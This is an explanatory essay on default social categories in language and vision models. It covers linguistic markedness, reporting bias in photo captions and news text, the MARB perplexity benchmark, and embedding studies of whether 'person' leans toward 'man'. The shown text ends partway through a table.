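# Default categories and social bias in pretrained language and vision models

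## What makes a category the default

A default category is the social category that people assume when none is named. Someone in the United States who captions two photographs may write "an Asian girl" under the first and "a girl" under the second, and many readers will picture the second girl as white, although the caption doesn't give her race. English has many similar pairs, such as "a doctor" and "a woman doctor", or "a couple" and "a gay couple". Language and image models learn from text and captions written this way and can pick up the same pattern, so that a request for "a person" produces a white man more often than the request justifies. Linguists call the category that speakers leave unmentioned "unmarked" and the one they tend to name "marked".

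### From speech sounds to people

The terms "marked" and "unmarked" come from the study of speech sounds. In the 1930s Nikolai Trubetzkoy described pairs of sounds in which one member has a feature that the other lacks, and he called the feature a mark. Deciding which member has the mark takes care, as Martin Haspelmath explains in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* (2006), because d can be described as t plus voicing, but t can equally be described as d plus tenseness. Trubetzkoy settled such cases by looking at positions where the contrast disappears. At the end of a German syllable, speakers pronounce only t, which stands in for both sounds, so d is the one with the mark.

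Roman Jakobson applied the idea to meaning in 1932. One of his examples was a pair of Russian words for donkeys, which works much like "lion" and "lioness" in English. "Lioness" specifies a female, while "lion" leaves the sex open, so a speaker can use it for a male or for lions in general. But when someone contrasts the two words, as in "Is that a lioness? No, a lion," "lion" means a male. Linda Waugh (1982), in *Marked and unmarked*, discusses these two uses as the zero-interpretation, which leaves the matter open, and the minus-interpretation, which gives the opposite of the marked term.

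The minus-interpretation is the relevant one for social defaults. The dictionary definition of "girl" covers girls of every race, but a reader who pictures a white girl has given the word a minus-interpretation, in which it contrasts with "Asian girl", "Black girl" and other terms that specify race.

Jakobson thought that asymmetries of this kind ran through culture as well as grammar, as Joan Bybee notes in a history of the concept. Waugh applied the idea to social categories, treating heterosexuality as unmarked and homosexuality as marked. Masculinity tends to be the unmarked gender, and American texts typically mention race only when the person is not white. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), a study of how language models describe people, builds on that work and includes power in its definition of markedness. Members of dominant groups go unlabeled and count as the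 default, while labels set everyone else apart.

That definition covers how many words a speaker uses, what a hearer assumes, and which group is socially dominant. These often coincide, but they don't have to.

### Four senses that come apart

"Marked" can mean that an expression has extra linguistic form, such as the "-ess" of "lioness" or the adjective in "Asian girl". It can also mean that the expression or the thing it refers to is rarer, that a word has a narrower meaning than its counterpart, or that a person or thing departs from what a community treats as normal.

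A longer word does not always have a narrower meaning. "Princess" is longer than "prince", just as "actress" is longer than "actor", yet "prince" is as specific about gender as "princess". Terms can also differ in form without a corresponding difference in meaning. "Mare" and "female hippo" both name the female of a species, and English has a single word for only the first, presumably because its speakers have had much more to say about female horses.

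Frequency also doesn't always identify the default. In the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which has more than a billion words, "wife" occurs 182,348 times and "husband" 132,345 times. By frequency, "husband" would be the marked term, contrary to the idea of a male norm. Frequency in text is also a poor guide to frequency in the world. Haspelmath points out that "beetle" is much rarer than "dog" although the world has many more beetles. People write about what they find worth mentioning, so how often they mention something can differ from how often it is true. Researchers call this gap reporting bias, and it is one way a model can acquire a default.

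A norm can shift without any change in how common each category is. In a 1930 letter, Jakobson described how Soviet policy moved from presuming that people supported the regime to presuming that they opposed it, though nobody had counted supporters in between.

The older linguistic senses don't fit race in English well. "An Asian girl" and "a white girl" have the same form, an adjective and a noun, and each is narrower than "a girl" to the same degree. The asymmetry is in how often speakers include the adjective and what hearers conclude when it is missing.

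Haspelmath runs word pairs through a set of test sentences, and "man", often cited as the classic unmarked term, fails nearly all of them. For example, "I saw a man" cannot be true of a woman, whereas "I saw a lion" can be true of a lioness. "Man" includes women only in generic statements, and it is the only English word he finds that behaves this way. So any male default in present-day English would have to be in words like "person", "user" and "doctor", which cover women but which people may still read as male.

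### The case for dropping the word

Haspelmath thinks linguists should give up the term "markedness". He counts twelve senses in the literature, which he sorts into complexity, difficulty, abnormality, and a group of properties that tend to occur together. He argues that linguists who use the word in one sense are often unaware of the others, and that the term is unnecessary once a writer says plainly which sense is meant. "Rare in texts" and "has an extra suffix" are both clearer than "marked". He explains much of what looked like a deep structural principle by frequency of use, because people shorten what they say often and build longer expressions for what they say rarely. He repeated his conclusion about the term in a later paper, *Explaining grammatical coding asymmetries*.

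One of Haspelmath's examples bears directly on social defaults. In Maidu, a Native American language, the word *majdy* means "human being", but speakers also use it for a member of their own people. They call a Yana person *kombom majdy* and a white person *wolem majdy*. Haspelmath prefers to say that *majdy* just means "human being" and that hearers infer the ethnicity, though one could also describe Maidu as the unmarked ethnicity. Because a Maidu speaker who meant an outsider would have said so, a listener who hears the plain word concludes that the person is Maidu.

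This account explains well how a hearer gets from "a girl" to "a white girl" using only ordinary inference from what the speaker left out. It does not answer the social question of whose category people can leave out, and in which company. The Maidu example also shows that white people are the labelled group in some languages. For expectations of this sort outside grammar, Haspelmath uses the phrase "default expectation", which is close to what researchers who study models mean by a default.

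The objection is weaker if each sense is tested separately. Sprouse, Messick and Bobaljik did this for frequency and meaning in *Gender asymmetries in ellipsis*. Haspelmath had briefly suggested that relative frequency helps to explain why some masculine nouns can cover women and others cannot. To test this, Sprouse and his colleagues needed a measure of meaning that did not depend on word counts, so they used sentences in which the noun is not repeated. "John is an actor, and Mary is too" sounds fine, but "Mary is an actress, and John is too" does not. With "prince" and "princess", both orders sound wrong. For each pair of nouns, they calculated how much more a mismatched name worsened the sentence when the feminine noun came first than when the masculine noun did. A large difference means that the masculine noun leaves gender open.

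One study tested 58 English pairs such as "actor" and "actress", nearly all there are, on a seven-point scale and kept the answers of 712 participants. When the results were compared with word counts, relative frequency explained at most 5% of the variation, and the data were roughly three to five times more likely if the two were unrelated than if they were related. For example, "actress" occurs 0.57 times for each "actor" and "princess" 0.59 times for each "prince", practically the same ratio, yet the two pairs behave quite differently.

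A few subsets of the nouns show a correlation, such as those left after dropping all words below certain frequencies, which may be why the frequency account looked plausible. Haspelmath had also named frequency as only one of several factors, so the experiment refutes a stronger claim than the one he made. It does not establish what determines the meanings, and Sprouse and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that markedness is the explanation. But it shows that two of the senses of markedness can be measured separately and can give different results, so the claim that a model "exhibits markedness" is unclear unless it specifies which sense was measured.

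### Local reversal

Haspelmath compares "male nurse", where the man gets the adjective, with "priest" and "priestess", where the woman gets the suffix in a profession that men dominated. Linguists call the reversal between such pairs markedness reversal, or local markedness. The man's word also has the extra ending in "widow" and "widower", and "widow" appears more than eight times as often as "widower" in the English corpus counts that Sprouse and colleagues list.

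Reversals can also happen over time. When Europeans brought sheep to Chiapas in Mexico, speakers of the Mayan languages Tzeltal and Tzotzil named them "cotton deer". As sheep became more important than deer in local life, speakers dropped "cotton". In the Tzeltal of Tenejapa, the plain word now means only sheep, and speakers must add "wild" to mean deer. Tzotzil speakers also use the plain word for sheep, but it can still mean deer because adding "wild" is optional. Defaults can reverse outside language too. Naked bathers are the exception on most beaches but the norm on nudist beaches.

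A group is therefore the default only for a particular word in a particular setting. In the same language or model, men may be the default for "person" and women for "nurse". Auditors cannot use a prompt that mentions an occupation to learn how a model treats people in general, because the occupation has its own default.

### Whom people picture

Psychologists have studied for decades whom people imagine when they think of no one in particular. *Anonymously male* (Bailey and LaFrance, 2016) reports a 1991 experiment by Hamilton in which 75% of participants who imagined "the most typical person" imagined a man. In reading experiments that Merritt and colleagues published in 1995 and 2006, about 75% of participants labelled a character male when the text gave the character a gender-neutral name and no pronouns.

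People can make the same assumption about pictures. Popular social media sites display grey silhouettes, meant to be neutral, for users without a photograph. Bailey and LaFrance asked 50 men and women to rate these silhouettes on scales from "woman" to "man". Overall, participants rated them as more male than neutral.

Parents seem to pass on the habit of treating male as the default. *Kids and Girls* found that parents in the United States, when describing characters to children, used neutral labels more for boys than for girls and gendered labels more for girls than for boys. The pattern held when the characters behaved neutrally or stereotypically but reversed when they behaved against stereotype, perhaps a sign that the "person" parents had in mind was a boy who fits the stereotype.

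Grammar, such as the long use of "he" for everyone in English, cannot fully explain the male default. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a research review, cites evidence of a male bias even for the pronouns of Finnish and Turkish, which have no gender.

The default also depends on who is asked. When Bailey and LaFrance asked participants for a typical person, men almost exclusively named a man, but only half of the women did. People may base their idea of a person partly on themselves. Burkins, Kurdi and Bailey examined this in *Men as people, women as gendered*, using three studies with 1,627 participants and the Implicit Association Test, which infers how closely people link two ideas from how fast they sort words that share a response key. Both men and women tended to link "person" with men and "gender" with women, and both linked "person" with themselves more than with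 others. The links from "person" to men and to oneself are consistent for men but conflict for women. A model has no such self-image, but if men wrote most of its training text, it could learn some of their tendency to treat a man as the typical person.

*Investigation of gender bias in the mental imagery of faces*, by contrast, found that 645 participants in several countries, including Norway, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States, imagined a generic "person" with a face more like a woman's than a man's. The result surprised the researchers, who replicated it in a preregistered follow-up with 115 Americans. They suggest that people may think of the typical person as male but imagine the default face as female. If so, even humans have at least two defaults for "person", and there is no strong reason to expect a text model and an image model to have the same default.

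Researchers have not settled why men are the default. Bailey, LaFrance and Dovidio (2019), in *Is Man the Measure of All Things?*, review research on androcentrism, the tendency to treat men as the neutral standard and women as the special case. They evaluate three possible explanations: people may encounter more examples of men than of women, they may regard masculinity as closer to an ideal, or masculinity may be more common than femininity. The first and third concern frequency, and the second concerns a norm. Training text could in principle transmit any of them, but frequency is the easiest to see in a system that learns from how often things occur in its data.

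Evidence on race is thinner, and some of it is indirect. The review of pronoun research reports that people often perceive an unspecified person as white. The best-known experiments concern the word "American". In 2005 Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji published six studies of how closely people associate it with white, Black and Asian Americans. Participants professed egalitarian views, but in the last five studies they associated "American" more closely with white Americans than with either other group. Even when participants said that Black athletes who represented the United States at the Olympics were more American than white Americans, implicit measures showed the reverse. Asian American participants shared the association of "American" with white Americans, but Black participants did not.

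These results are strong evidence of an association between "American" and "white", but they don't establish that white is the default. The association makes it likely that someone who hears "an American" will picture a white person, but it doesn't show that they do.

Defaults also exist within social groups. *Multi-region investigation of 'man' as default in attitudes* builds on research finding that people treat men as the default members of many racial groups, so "Black people" brings Black men to mind first. A Black woman can then differ from the default "person" in both race and gender, and a test that varies only one of these will miss part of the difference.

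### What a default is not

Most research on social bias in models deals with stereotypes, meaning associations between a group and a trait or role. A model with strong stereotypes doesn't necessarily have strong defaults. To illustrate, suppose two models each receive many requests that leave gender open, and someone records the percentage of men in each model's results.

| Request | Model A | Model B |
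|---|---|---|
| "a person" | 50% | 90% |
| "an engineer" | 90% | 90% |
| "a nurse" | 10% | 90% |

A model's stereotypes are separate from its default category. Suppose Model A has many stereotypes, but they are symmetrical. For example, it links engineering to men exactly as strongly as it links nursing to women. It has no default gender, because it shows no preference for a plain "person". Model B outputs a man nine times out of ten, whatever the job, so men are its default even though it has no stereotypes about work.

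An auditor who tests only engineers cannot tell the two models apart. Subtracting the figure for nurses from the figure for engineers gives 80 percentage points for Model A and zero for Model B, so an auditor who relies on this difference may well certify Model B as unbiased. Many standard measures, including association tests such as WEAT, compare groups or roles in this way, and a default that raises every figure equally cancels out. The two models also need different remedies, since weakening the link between women and nursing would help only Model A.

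Real models will usually have both stereotypes and a general default, and the two interact. When asked for "a nurse" with no gender specified, Model A produces a woman. This is a default for the word "nurse", and it comes from a stereotype. Finding the general default requires a neutral prompt that doesn't mention gender, race, age or occupation.

A default also differs from a population share. In a country where 60% of people are white, an image generator that returns white people for 60% of requests for "a person" reproduces the share, and one that returns them for 95% greatly exceeds it. Even a model that has learned the 60% figure exactly will return a white person every time if it always gives its most probable answer, so an absolute default can arise from accurate statistics. A lopsided result can be harmless if the request itself is lopsided, as when a model shows only men for "a past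 US president" because all past US presidents have been men. These judgments require a population to compare with, and for a bare "person" it is unclear whether that should be the world, one country, or the people who use the model.

Unequal accuracy is also distinct from having a default category. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, cite studies in which facial recognition systems failed on the faces of women with darker skin and emotion recognition systems did worst on older adults. Checking the output against a correct answer reveals such errors, but a model may have a default without making any. For example, a captioning model might never mistake a woman for a man, yet write "a person on a bicycle" when the cyclist is a man and "a woman on a bicycle" when the cyclist is a woman. Every caption would be true, and the model would be equally accurate for both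 groups. The default would appear only when someone compared the captions and counted how often each group was called "a person". A group's scarcity in the training data could well contribute to both problems, but fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

### The models in question

How a default shows up depends on what a model outputs. The oldest systems in this literature output embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, sentences or images. Training gives similar numbers to things that occur in similar contexts. Researchers compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The maximum is 1, and 0 means the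 two directions are perpendicular. In these systems, a default may appear as a higher similarity between "person" and "man" than between "person" and "woman".

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given "The person said that", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. If "he" gets 0.30 and "she" gets 0.10, "he" is three times as likely. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Some models instead fill in a blank in the middle of a sentence, but researchers can measure a preference in much the same way. The model generates text by choosing words according to these probabilities, so researchers can either read the probabilities directly or collect many outputs and count how often each word appears.

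An image-text model scores how well a caption fits a picture. The best-known is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text scraped from the English-language internet. As Wolfe and Caliskan describe it, CLIP uses one network to embed images and another to embed text in a shared space. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the image's similarity to the other captions in the same batch. CLIP can only rank the captions it is given, not write its own, so a default takes the form of a preference, such as ranking "a photo of a person" above "a photo of a white person" when the picture shows a white person.

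Image generators turn text into pictures. Many start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by an embedding of the request. A picture of a person has to show a face, a skin color and an apparent age, so the generator must fill in whatever the request leaves out, including race, which a writer could leave unspecified. Because the noise differs each time, the same request produces different people, so the default is a proportion over many images.

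A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Its defaults can appear in what it leaves out when it describes a photograph, and in what it fills in when the photograph does not show the answer to the question.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to continue text. Most chat systems people use have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of requests with suitable answers. Developers often add a stage in which the model learns from ratings of its replies. This later training can greatly change how a model talks about people. A tuned model may write "they" where the pretrained one would have written "he", or ask which gender the user has in mind. Separate tests are needed to tell whether the underlying preference is gone or has only stopped showing in ordinary replies.

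## How leaving out the obvious teaches a model its defaults

Much reporting bias comes from writers leaving out what readers will assume anyway. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this habit in 1975 with his maxim of quantity, under which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. In 2000, Stephen Levinson extended the idea to listeners, who take a plain expression to mean the typical case. He called this the expression's default interpretation. A speaker who means something unusual therefore has to add a word.

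In *Introducing MARB*, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) apply both ideas to descriptions of people. They begin with the stock example of bananas, which most people would call yellow even though "green banana" tends to appear more often in text than "yellow banana". Someone who had never seen fruit and went by word counts would get the color wrong. They explain two real photo captions, "a little girl" and "an Asian girl", in the same way, but two captions aren't enough to establish that the first annotator left out whiteness because it seemed too obvious to mention.

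Gordon and Van Durme (2013) were the first to count such gaps, while studying whether a computer could learn common sense by tallying statements on the web, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. Plane crashes come up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and over 100,000 motorcycle crashes.

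Gordon and Van Durme also saw that Grice's maxim only partly explains what people mention. People mention things they care about even when those things are ordinary, which is why "brown hair" appears more often than "red hair" in their counts, though by much less than the ratio of brown-haired to red-haired people would suggest. A race label in a caption may therefore mean that the writer didn't expect a person of that race or that the writer thought race mattered to the story, and counting the labels doesn't show which.

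Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, turned the gap into a model. Annotators call a yellow scooter yellow but don't say so of bananas, and a classifier that learns directly from their captions will copy the omission. So they split the probability that a person writes a given word about an image into two parts, whether the thing is there and whether it is worth mentioning:

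P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | present) × P(present) + P(mentioned | absent) × P(absent)

A network with this split roughly doubled the average precision of one without it at predicting people's Flickr tags, from 5.7 to 11.2 points. It also recognized objects better, so the omissions are regular enough for a model to learn them separately from what the pictures show. For social groups, P(present) corresponds to a group's share of the people described, and P(mentioned | present) is its mention rate.

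### An invented example

Suppose writers describe 100 people once each. Seventy belong to group A, which the writers mention 2% of the time, and thirty belong to group B, which they mention 50% of the time.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People described | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Descriptions that name the group | 1.4 | 15 | 16.4 |
| Bare descriptions ("a person") | 68.6 | 15 | 83.6 |

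Of the 83.6 descriptions without a group label, 82% are of someone in group A. The label for group B appears about 11 times as often as the label for group A, although group A has more than twice as many people as group B.

A next-word predictor trained on these phrases will give the bare noun a probability of about 0.84, "B person" 0.15 and "A person" 0.014. If a tester makes it fill the blank in "a ___ person" with one of the two labels, it will choose B about 91% of the time. B looks like the default on that test, even though the bare noun refers to A four times out of five. The phrases alone don't show which group the bare noun refers to, so the predictor needs other clues in the surrounding text, such as names, places or hair color. A model trained on captioned pictures can learn this more easily, because 82% of the pictures with a bare caption show someone from group A.

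Let p be A's share of the people, and a and b the two mention rates. Then:

- odds that a bare description refers to A rather than B = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/(1 − b)
- odds that a label is A rather than B = p/(1 − p) × a/b

The population ratio appears in both lines, so a count of labels is hard to interpret without separating mention rate from population share. In the example, population contributes a factor of 2.3 to the odds for the bare noun, and omission contributes 1.96. Either factor alone could produce a default. If mention rates were equal, 70% of bare descriptions would still refer to A. If the groups were the same size but the mention rates stayed unequal, 66% would.

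The two lines also behave differently when writers seldom name either group. If a is 0.1% and b is 2%, B's mention rate is 20 times A's, but (1 − a)/(1 − b) is only 1.02, so omission hardly changes whom the bare noun refers to. Real captions fall in this range.

### What people write under photographs

van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, examined a collection of about 30,000 photographs, each with five captions by crowd workers. The workers seemed to mention a baby's race only if the baby was Black or Asian. To check, van Miltenburg sorted by hand all 697 photographs that had "baby" in a caption and searched the captions for phrases such as "white baby". With two false hits for "white baby stroller" removed, the counts work out as follows.

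| Babies | Photographs | Captions | Captions with a race label | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 2,520 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Asian | 66 | 330 | 9 | 2.7% |
| Black | 36 | 180 | 8 | 4.4% |

The gap is large, though it is based on 22 captions. Some of the Asian labels describe the mother, and the search would have missed "Asian infant". But even Black babies have no race label in more than 95% of their captions. White babies make up 83.2% of all babies in the table and 83.6% of those in captions with no race label. A model that learned from these captions would connect "a baby" with white babies, almost entirely because the babies in the photographs are mostly white.

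The same holds for COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs with five captions each. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky had workers judge the skin color of people in 15,762 of its images and estimated how often captions name race. The rate was 0.03% for people who appear white and 0.54% for people who appear Black, which is 18 times as high. When a caption did call someone white, it also mentioned a person of another race 26.9% of the time. Images of lighter-skinned people outnumber those of darker-skinned people by 9.2 to 1, and omission increases that ratio by only about 0.5%.

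In these datasets, omission therefore has little effect on the bare noun but a large effect on the label. "White" hardly ever describes a person standing alone, so a model has few examples for learning to connect the word with such pictures. This may contribute to CLIP's label preferences.

Models can also mention race at different rates than the annotators do. Zhao and colleagues trained six captioning systems on COCO, and five never produced a racial term. The word "Japanese" occurs 69 times in the training captions, but one system never used it. The same system used "soaked" six times, although that word occurs only 61 times in the training captions. The sixth system used racial or cultural terms for 14 images, and for 10 of them the human captions had no such term. It incorrectly described people as "Indian" and "Mexican".

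Which people seem too ordinary to label depends on who writes the caption. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, Dutch and German captions of the same 1,014 photographs. Dutch and German workers called people white only to contrast them with someone else in the picture, and the English captions did the same with five exceptions. All three groups of workers came from countries with white majorities. When other researchers collected Chinese captions, a woman whom English speakers had called Asian was described as "middle-aged" instead. Japanese workers who described COCO images wrote "foreign" and "overseas" so often that the researchers collecting those captions changed the instructions to forbid it.

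Van Miltenburg and colleagues also found reasons for ethnicity labels that are unrelated to a racial default. Workers mentioned ethnicity when people wore traditional dress, including Scotsmen in kilts, and they may have mentioned it when a picture was dull and there was little else to describe.

Omission explains gender defaults much less well than racial ones. English captions in that comparison most often opened with "A man" (760 times, against 367 for "A woman"), and the Dutch and German captions had a similar ratio. "A person" was not among the five most common openings in any of the languages. Caption writers routinely mention that someone is a man, so a model can't acquire a male default from captions in quite the way it might acquire a white one. It could still acquire one from nouns like "doctor", or from seeing more men.

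Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, say CLIP models treat men as the default because the training data contains more men than women. LAION-400M is a collection of web images with accompanying text, on which developers have trained open versions of CLIP. Using automatic classifiers, they labelled about 200 million people in it and found that 42% were men and 35% were women. White people made up 28%, about four times the next largest group, and the classifier could not identify a race for more than half of the people. The gender imbalance amounts to six men for every five women, which seems too small to produce a strong default by itself, and the larger racial imbalance is more likely to do so.

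Girrbach and colleagues also report that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. For each of a long list of words for people, such as "sailor", they compared the proportion of women in pictures captioned with the word to how far the model leaned toward women for that word. A straight line fitted to the points accounted for 60–70% of the variation between words. This is good evidence about where stereotypes come from, but the percentage can't be used to detect a general male default, which would shift every word equally and leave it unchanged. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who weren't white.

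### Captions that models write

Developers now train many vision-language models partly on captions written by other models, which can write at length without tiring. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) show that this hasn't ended reporting bias, at least for the four kinds of information they studied: position, time, number and negation. All four were scarce in web captions. Captions by crowd workers and text generated by GPT-4 had more of some, but gaps remained. Larger models and more data didn't make up for the missing information, except to some extent in counting, and adding translated captions from other languages didn't help.

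Annotators mentioned more of what they usually leave out when they were explicitly asked to. Kamath and colleagues gave annotators the same 100 COCO images with different instructions. Under COCO's original instructions, 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 mentioned what came before or after the moment shown. When annotators were asked to include these things, the figures rose to 52 and 44. Requiring longer captions only produced more of what people already tended to mention.

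They did not study social groups, and race differs from their four cases because naming it takes one word and no effort. Their result for instructions probably still applies, since annotators can see race and choose not to mention it. They also argue that missing color words do little damage to models that process images, because a model can learn "yellow" from scooters and apply it to bananas. This seems less likely to work for race, because "white" does not refer to the same color in people as it does in horses.

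Vision-language models show the same asymmetry as humans when they write about people. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared what models wrote about Black and white people in matching pictures. The text about Black people often used "Black" and "African-American", while the text about white people did not use "white" or "Caucasian". *VisBias* (2025) lists the words that distinguish descriptions of other groups from descriptions of white men. "Asian" is on the list for four of six systems, including GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not for GPT-4o. Many of the other listed words, such as "desk" and "laptop", seem to name things in the pictures. Lists of distinctive words show which descriptions use a word more, but not how often they use it, so they can't show whether a training set of machine-written captions would have a wider or narrower gap than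 COCO.

### Race labels in the news

Text without pictures is harder to study, because nobody can check whom a bare noun refers to. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez began with the News on the Web corpus, 20 billion words from online newspapers and magazines, and calculated how often a race label comes before each of three nouns. Their probabilities are easier to read as labels per 100,000 uses of the noun.

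| Label | "person" | "woman" | "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 380 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| White | 190 | 480 | 530 |
| Asian | 17 | 130 | 46 |
| Hispanic | 4 | 23 | 18 |
| Native American | 1 | 32 | 10 |
| Native Hawaiian | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rarest label doesn't necessarily belong to the default group, because these counts depend on both how often writers mention a group's race and the group's share of the people described. "White" comes second for all three nouns and is about 20 times as common as "Hispanic" before "woman". "Black woman" is 3.3 times as common as "white woman", but if the news described five white women for each Black woman (a ratio assumed for illustration), its writers would be mentioning a Black woman's race about 17 times as often as a white woman's. Writers also use words like "Latina" instead of "Hispanic", and the table doesn't count those.

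Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez compared the counts with the 2020 US census. Larger groups tended to get more labels (a rank correlation of 0.67), but not in proportion to their size (a linear correlation of 0.21, which was not statistically significant). The researchers take the mismatch as a sign of reporting bias. This is reasonable, but journalists don't cover the population evenly, which could explain part of the mismatch.

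### The MARB test

MARB (Marked Attribute and Reporting Bias) is a dataset that tests whether language models have learned defaults from what people leave unsaid. It has 28,500 template sentences from a large web corpus, 9,500 each with "a person", "a woman" and "a man". A script inserts descriptors of race, queerness or disability, so that "I was talking to a woman" becomes "I was talking to a trans woman" or "I was talking to a straight woman". The original sentence is called unmarked, and any version with a descriptor is called marked, even if the descriptor is "white" or "straight".

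The test asks how much harder the added word makes a sentence to predict. The measure is perplexity, which for a sentence of N words is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | the words before it))

A sentence has a perplexity of 10 if the model gives each word a probability of 1/10, and less predictable sentences have higher perplexity. For models that fill in blanks, a variant hides each word in turn and measures how well the model predicts it from the words on both sides.

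For every template, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez subtracted the perplexity of the unmarked sentence from that of the marked one. They summarized the differences with a rank-biserial correlation. To calculate it, they ranked the differences by size, ignoring sign, then subtracted the sum of the ranks of the negative differences from that of the positive ones and divided the result by the sum of all ranks. For example, differences of +5, +2 and −1 have ranks 3, 2 and 1, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A score of 1 means the descriptor raised perplexity in every sentence, and 0 means the rises and falls balanced out.

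They tested race on three fill-in-the-blank models, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. Each cell gives the score after "woman" and then after "man".

| Descriptor | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.90 |
| black | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.71 |
| Hispanic | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| white | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.72 |

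Race descriptors were less surprising after "woman" than after "man", with one tiny exception ("white" in BERT). The gap was widest for "Asian", which is consistent with the news counts, where "Asian woman" is almost three times as common as "Asian man".

Three models that predict the next word, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, were tested on queerness, and the average scores were again lower for women. The differences were clearest in Mistral, where "bisexual" scored 0.32 after "woman" and 0.62 after "man", and "transgender" scored 0.62 and 0.92. Most scores in Llama and Gemma were between 0.95 and 1, which leaves little room for a difference. "Straight" scored slightly higher after "woman" than after "man" in all three models.

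### What the scores can't settle

Every descriptor, including "white" and "straight", raised perplexity in every model. That alone doesn't show a social default, because adding a word raises perplexity whenever the word is harder to predict than the average word in the sentence, other things being equal. Adding "tall" would probably raise it too. The predictor in the invented example likewise gives the bare noun a higher probability than the noun with either label.

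"White" and "black" were the least surprising race terms in all three models, with overall scores between 0.71 and 0.74, while "Hispanic" scored above 0.9. A consistent white default should instead make "white" the most surprising, because writers would have the least reason to use it. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest that the models reflect an American discourse that treats race as a matter of black and white. Another likely reason is that both words are also colors. In LAION, Kamath and colleagues found "black" in 3.2% of captions and "white" in 3%, often in phrases like "black shoes". Frequent use in training data makes these adjectives easier for a model to predict before any noun.

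RoBERTa distinguishes capital letters from lowercase ones, and its overall score was 0.89 for "Black" but 0.72 for "black". The gap between these two spellings for the same group is wider than the gap between "Asian" (0.84) and "white" (0.74).

Sentence length also distorts the scores. If every word in a four-word sentence has a probability of 1/10, adding a descriptor with a probability of 1/1,000 raises the perplexity from 10 to 25. In a 20-word sentence, the same descriptor raises it only to about 12. MARB leaves out the shortest templates for this reason, and ranking the differences reduces the effect further, but neither step removes it. Some scores are also odd. "Allosexual", a rare word for someone who is not asexual, scores 0.78 in Llama, while the far more familiar "bisexual" scores 1.00. The cause might be the way Llama splits rare words into pieces, or an error in the published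 table, but it can hardly be ordinary usage.

None of this rules out a white default. If the training text describes several white people for each Black person, equally predictable race labels would mean that writers mention race much more often for Black people. And a model that assigns equal probability to "white woman" and "black woman" could still continue a story about "a woman" as though she were white, which MARB doesn't test.

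The evidence on queerness is a little closer to what a default predicts. "Gay man" was less surprising than "straight man" in all three models, by 0.03 or 0.04, even though most men are straight. But in Mistral, "cisgender" was less surprising overall than "transgender", at 0.74 against 0.80, and most people are cisgender. "Cisgender" occurs mainly in writing about gender, so its frequency depends more on how often people write about that topic than on how many people are cisgender.

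The difference between women and men is the most reliable of these results because it compares the same descriptor in the same model, so the color meanings, capital letters and extra word are the same on both sides. The template sentences differ, though, because MARB draws separate samples for "woman" and "man", and web pages may discuss women and men in different contexts. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez propose that further labels are more likely for women because being a woman is itself a marked attribute. They also point out that Asian women and trans women are often fetishized, which would raise the counts for phrases that show some of the widest gaps.

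## Whether "person" means "man" to a language model

Researchers have tested two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that models treat "person" as more similar to "man" than to "woman", and the second is that models infer "man" from "person". The cosine similarity of "person" and "man" is the same whichever word comes first, whereas being a man implies being a person but not the reverse. Two words can also have similar embeddings without either implying the other, as "Monday" and "Tuesday" do, because people use them in the same kinds of sentence.

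### Closer to "man" than to "woman"

The main evidence on similarity comes from Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*. They used word embeddings that the fastText algorithm learned from a 2017 web crawl of more than 630 billion words, mostly English. They listed 30 words for people (such as "someone", "humanity" and "they"), 38 for women and 36 for men. Then they calculated how similar each word for people was, on average, to the words for men and to the words for women.

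The averages were 0.16 for men and 0.14 for women, a difference of 0.017 before rounding. On the same scale, "scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher" and 0.204 with "smart", so the gap is small in absolute terms. But the 30 words also don't differ much from each other, so the gap is 0.47 standard deviations (d = 0.47), which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

Bailey and her colleagues then replaced the words for people with two lists of personality traits and a list of verbs for things people do or have done to them. They also ran preregistered replications of everything with GloVe, a different algorithm trained on web text. The table gives d for each comparison, and a positive d means the tested words were closer to the words for men.

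| Words compared | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
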